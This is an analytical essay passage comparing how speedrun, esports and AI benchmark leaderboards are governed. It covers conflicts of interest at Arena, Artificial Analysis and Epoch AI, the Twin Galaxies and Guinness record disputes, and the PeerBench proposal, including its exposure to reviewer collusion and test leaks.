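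The other precaution is to publicize corrections as widely as the accusations. There was no official public list of the coaching bans, so people relied on Liquipedia, a volunteer-run site. In mid-2022, a year after the appeal panel had cleared ToH1o, Liquipedia still listed him as barred from Majors until the end of 2023, because Valve hadn't confirmed otherwise. Valve emailed him in March 2023 to say that it didn't object to him taking part.

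## Who runs the leaderboard and who pays for it

No single organisation controlled the punishment of the Counter-Strike coaches, because ESL, ESIC and Valve each had power over different events. Speedrunning is simpler, because the volunteers who check the runs also keep the ranking. Both arrangements have predictable weaknesses, and AI leaderboards share most of them.

### Boards run by the players

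Under speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules*, a leaderboard belongs to its community and the moderators only curate it. Even the person who asked the site to create a board doesn't own it. A board should have at least three active moderators if enough qualified people are available, and they should normally be runners of the game. Moderators may not favour anyone, for example by moving a friend's run up the queue. Site staff can replace moderators who no longer represent the players or stop responding.

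*Guide to Good Moderation*, an older guide by stoot, tells moderators to accept votes they lose and to approve legitimate runs by people they dislike. In three and a half years on the site, stoot had seen almost all leaderboard disputes start with moderators who shut themselves off from the other players.

The volunteers' main problem is time. If a board receives a three-hour run every day, watching every run takes 21 hours a week, and a commenter on the guide warns that moderators who try this will burn out. In *Regarding the Board Verifiers*, the administrator of one unpaid team admits that the team can be slow and sometimes misses a glitch in a run submitted as glitchless or gets a time wrong.

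Speedrun.com also generally lets moderators approve their own runs, although some boards forbid it and the site's lowest-ranked volunteers can't do it. This may be unavoidable for a game with only one active moderator, but there is little reason to allow it on a board with three, since even an honest moderator can miss a mistake in their own run.

The same administrator gives an example of why a second check is useful. A member of the team submitted runs that broke a submission rule, and a colleague noticed. The team agreed to reject all the runs, including some it had already verified. The member accepted this at first but later fell out with the others. The administrator removed him and then banned him, for what the administrator describes as threats and slander. Moderators who know one another well can find it unpleasant to enforce the rules on a colleague, which is another reason for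 a fixed rule against self-approval.

### When the publisher is also the referee

Esports tournament organisers usually handle cheating themselves, and the organiser may be the game's publisher, as Sport Integrity Australia's *Background information brief to CEO esports* explains. A publisher can pay full-time officials, patch an exploit and ban an offender from every event it controls, none of which speedrun moderators can do.

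But the publisher also sells the event. If its officials discover on the morning of a final that the most popular team has used a banned exploit, the publisher has to decide whether to disqualify the team. Doing so would disappoint ticket holders, sponsors and a large online audience, and the publisher would lose money. Commercial pressure could also make a ruling unfairly harsh, if sponsors were angry and wanted a quick punishment.

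Riot's mistaken ruling against Vivo Keyd looked more like haste than greed, and Riot corrected it the next day. Still, Riot owned the game, ran the tournament and reviewed its own decision. If it had refused to reconsider, the team would have had no obvious place to appeal.

### Handing cases to an integrity body

Organisers can hand such decisions to ESIC. It began as the Esports Integrity Coalition, whose early members included the organisers ESL and DreamHack, the chipmaker Intel, a law firm and two betting sites, according to PC Gamer's *Esports Integrity Coalition launches in the UK*. In a presentation to Nevada's gambling regulator, ESIC described itself as a not-for-profit members' association that mainly fights match-fixing and betting fraud. Betting companies have a reason to support that work, because fixed matches cost them money. They don't vote on ESIC's direction, according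 to an article in the National Law Review.

ESIC doesn't sell tickets, so it has less to lose from banning a star than an organiser does. But it isn't completely separate from the industry, because the organisers whose events it polices are also its members. In 2024 it appointed executives from two of them, ESL FACEIT Group and BLAST, to an advisory board (The Esports Advocate, *Esports Integrity Commission Launches Global Esports Advisory Board*, 2024). Advising ESIC on industry problems is different from deciding cases, but a team banned from an ESL event might reasonably ask how ESIC keeps the two separate.

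ESIC's biggest weakness is that it has no power over non-members such as Valve. Sport Integrity Australia points out that a banned player may keep competing in the same game at a non-member's events.

Contracts can partly close this gap. ESIC and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, have since set up a tribunal for games and esports disputes, which companies can name in their agreements. The tribunal's authority then comes from the contract, so a company doesn't have to belong to ESIC to be bound by it. Benchmark organisers could do this quite easily by requiring every entrant to accept outside arbitration before submitting a score.

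### How Guinness relied on Twin Galaxies

An authority can be prestigious without checking its records well. Twin Galaxies was once the only major keeper of video game records, and for many years it was the exclusive partner of Guinness World Records, according to Perfect Pacman's *Why Speedrun.com should disassociate themselves from Guinness World Records*. Twin Galaxies often kept its tapes private, so other players had to trust its referees.

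Some of that trust was misplaced. Todd Rogers refereed for Twin Galaxies and verified scores by Billy Mitchell. He had long held a record of 5.51 seconds in the racing game Dragster, a time that a game publisher had originally verified. Twin Galaxies later ruled against the record and removed all of his scores, and Guinness stopped recognising them too. Rogers maintains his innocence.

When Guinness restored Mitchell's records in June 2020, it said that in disputed cases it would "typically defer to the original, contemporaneous adjudication". That is sensible if the first referee saw evidence that no longer exists. But people could still examine Mitchell's tapes, and Twin Galaxies had withdrawn its original approval after examining them in 2018. Guinness therefore preferred the first decision of its partner, Twin Galaxies, to the second, although the first came from a period when outsiders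 could check very little.

Guinness also cited new witnesses and expert analysis, but gave no detailed reasons. Perfect Pacman, a site strongly critical of Mitchell, asked three people who had helped build the case against him, and none had heard from Guinness. About two months later, speedrun.com ended its partnership with Guinness without saying exactly why.

Guinness's staff have often said that they lack the expertise to judge video game records and rely on specialists. A Guinness certificate therefore made a record more famous without making it much more reliable. The same is true when a respected newspaper or an investor's report repeats a benchmark score that only the developer has measured.

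### Who runs AI leaderboards

AI leaderboards fit roughly into the same scheme, with governments as an addition.

| Who runs it | In games | In AI | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Speedrun.com moderators | University research groups | Too little time or money |
| A company with something to sell | Riot, Valve | Arena, Artificial Analysis | A ruling can cost it business |
| A nonprofit that works with the industry | ESIC | Epoch AI | It needs cooperation from those it judges |
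| A public body | No close equivalent | CAISI, AISI | It depends on access and political support |

University groups most resemble speedrun moderators. Wohnig and colleagues point out that LiveBench, for example, depends on one team's willingness to keep writing new questions. Money is a bigger problem for these groups than for moderators. Models that reason at length cost more to test, and *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the expense is shutting out academic labs and startups.

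Public bodies such as CAISI and AISI don't need developers as customers, but they rely on them for access to unreleased models and full transcripts, and AISI has not always got all the access it wanted. People may also suspect a national agency of favouring its own country's companies.

Whoever runs a benchmark can influence the ranking by choosing the questions, without altering any scores. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This made the exam hard, but it also put those five models at a disadvantage against any newcomer. In an extreme case, models A and B might each solve half of a large set of tasks. If the organisers kept only the tasks that A solved and B failed, A would score 100% and B zero. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam may have meant no harm, but a company that sells testing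 could choose questions this way to please a customer.

### How Arena makes its money

Arena used to belong in the first row of the table. It started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In May 2025 LMArena, as it was then called, announced that it had raised $100 million from investors and promised to remain neutral. That September it launched a paid evaluation service for businesses and AI developers.

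The service's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $30 million around the end of 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts it at $100 million by June 2026. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, so Arena ranks models made by companies that pay it. Constantin adds that customers pay for what they use and the revenue isn't recurring, so an unhappy developer could presumably cut its spending quickly.

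This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, and some of its rules make favouritism harder. Arena publishes the code that turns votes into rankings, along with a fraction of its data. It also has a rule against stopping a public model's test, so a customer can't pay to hide a bad result.

Arena's leaderboard policy has no rule about paying customers. Arena normally gives each public model an equal chance of appearing in a battle, but it can adjust those chances, retire models and decide which data to release. Outsiders have only part of the data, so they can't fully check whether Arena makes these choices in the same way for customers and non-customers. Arena discloses in its *FAQ* that it sells evaluations to AI developers. It would be more useful to mark customers' models on the leaderboard itself and have someone outside the company review complaints that involve a customer.

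### Two other ways to disclose funding

Artificial Analysis calls itself "the independent benchmarking company for AI" on its website, but it also sells services to the companies whose models it ranks. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertises subscriptions for AI labs and other businesses from $3,000 a quarter, and a launch service that offers "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". The company may well be independent in the sense that no AI developer controls it, but readers could easily take the word to mean that developers don't pay it.

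The size of the payments matters. A lab on the cheapest subscription pays $12,000 a year, and losing that would hardly hurt the company. A lab that buys help with every launch might pay much more. Readers would need to know roughly how much of the company's income comes from each developer it ranks.

The nonprofit Epoch AI discloses more. Its *Our Funding* names donors and the amounts they gave, and lists Epoch's work for other organisations. Its work for OpenAI includes developing FrontierMath, which caused the earlier dispute over access, and auditing FrontierMath's data in 2026. Epoch has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and advised the European Union's AI Office.

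The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind give years but no amounts, and Epoch may leave out work worth less than $30,000. Even so, a reader who sees an OpenAI model at the top of FrontierMath can now find out in a minute that OpenAI paid for the test, which wasn't possible in November 2024.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Wohnig and colleagues mention credit-rating agencies such as Moody's as an example of credible oversight, but the comparison is awkward. Companies that issue bonds generally pay for their own ratings. This was publicly known before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies still gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that then collapsed.

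### PeerBench's monthly exams

Wohnig and colleagues propose a system called PeerBench that would avoid relying on one organisation. Many reviewers, known as validators, would write the tests, run the models and check one another's work. Each validator proves their identity and puts down a deposit. They start with two reputation scores, one for the tests they write and one for their reviews of other people's tests. A round takes about a month:

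1. Each validator writes a secret test and publishes its hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one question would change the code, so nobody can quietly swap the test after seeing the results.
2. The validator gives the test to every model entered in that subject and publishes hashes of the answers.
3. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions. The validator reveals these, and others run them again and investigate any large difference.
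4. At the end of the round, the validators publish everything, rate one another's tests and retire the questions.

A model's final score is its average over all the tests, with better-rated tests counting for more. The system ranks test writers, reviewers and models separately. Developers have to enter before the round starts, so they can't see a score before deciding whether it counts. Only models that came out before the validators wrote the questions are eligible, which rules out training on that round's test.

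The design deals well with old questions and selective reporting but is weaker on supervision. Although its principles call for models to run in a sealed environment, validators in the prototype send questions to servers that the developers may control, so developers could still use undisclosed test-time methods.

### Could reviewers rig it?

Wohnig and colleagues leave a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work. The current draft needs one because reviewers gain reputation when their rating of a test is close to its final rating, and that final rating is based on the reviewers' own ratings, weighted by reputation.

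Suppose a test deserves 3 out of 10. Honest reviewers give it 3, while a group working for one developer gives it 9 because the questions suit that developer's model. If the group holds a share c of the total reputation, and the final rating is a weighted average, it comes to

3(1 − c) + 9c = 3 + 6c.

The honest reviewers are then 6c points away from the final rating, and the dishonest group is 6(1 − c) points away. With 40% of the reputation, the group raises the rating to 5.4 but looks less accurate than the honest reviewers, so it loses influence. With 60%, it raises the rating to 6.6 and the honest reviewers look less accurate. The group's influence can then grow every round until PeerBench expels honest reviewers and takes their deposits.

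Identity checks make it harder to invent reviewers, but a company could pay real ones. If all reviewers had equal reputations, it would need 21 to outvote 20 honest ones. With a $1,000 deposit per reviewer, that would tie up $21,000, less than the cost of GPT-6 Astra's best Standard run on ARC-AGI-3. The company would also have to pay the reviewers, but it would get the deposits back if the plan worked.

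The same rule discourages honest experts from disagreeing. A reviewer who spots a wrong answer that 19 others missed will be far from the consensus and lose reputation despite being right. It would be better to plant some tests with known flaws and judge reviewers by whether they find the flaws.

A single validator could also send a test to a developer in advance. The hash wouldn't change, and a second run would produce the same inflated score. Wohnig and colleagues expect to catch this by comparing results between validators. If a model scores 60% on each of 19 tests and 90% on a leaked one, the leak stands out and adds only 1.5 points to the average. Small gains on several leaked tests would be harder to detect, because a model might really be better at those subjects.

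### Could it find enough reviewers?

PeerBench would also need a lot of work from its validators. Suppose each one writes 50 questions a month at half an hour per question, then reviews five other tests of the same length at five minutes per question. Writing takes 25 hours and reviewing about 21, so the total is more than a full working week every month. That doesn't include rerunning anything. Mathematics, coding and translation would also each need their own experts.

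Validators can't safely skim questions the way a speedrun moderator can skim a run that ranks 122nd, because they may approve one with the wrong answer. The questions also last for only one round. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that good questions are hard to produce and suggest keeping some secret for reuse. This would save work, but outsiders would have to wait longer to check those questions.

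A shortage of reviewers would also make collusion easier. If a subject had only five reviewers with equal reputations, three could control its ratings. PeerBench would therefore be most vulnerable in specialised subjects, where buyers may find it hardest to judge a model themselves.

Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing organisation, such as MLCommons (which runs MLPerf) or the American standards agency NIST, could host the system. Modest entry fees and public money would cover the costs. A standard fee paid in advance is better than a contract with one developer, because the host earns the same amount whoever wins. If fees were the main source of income, though, the host would still have a reason to avoid tests that might drive developers away. Public money would reduce that pressure and could pay reviewers in subjects that attract few volunteers.

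### Judging companies with far more money

Speedrun moderators mostly judge their peers. They play the same game, so they can often tell from experience whether a trick is plausible. Runners also want recognition from the other people on the leaderboard, which gives even unpaid moderators some power over them.

A benchmark's maintainers may be a few researchers judging some of the world's richest companies. They can't train a similar model to check whether a company's score is plausible. They may need the company's permission to test its model at all, and a company that dislikes a ruling can advertise its score on another benchmark.

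Legal threats are also more serious for AI leaderboards. Mitchell was one arcade player, and his case against Twin Galaxies lasted for years. Perfect Pacman asked what would happen if somebody with similar resources sued speedrun.com. A large AI company could spend much more, and a university group might withdraw an accurate finding to avoid the cost of defending it. Before publishing its first penalty, the group should find out whether its university would pay for a lawyer.

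Arena can now afford lawyers, engineers and expensive tests, but part of the money comes from companies on its leaderboard. Although a small research group has no customers to please, it may have to ask a developer for free access to run the test. That access is also a form of funding, and the group should list it beside the score.
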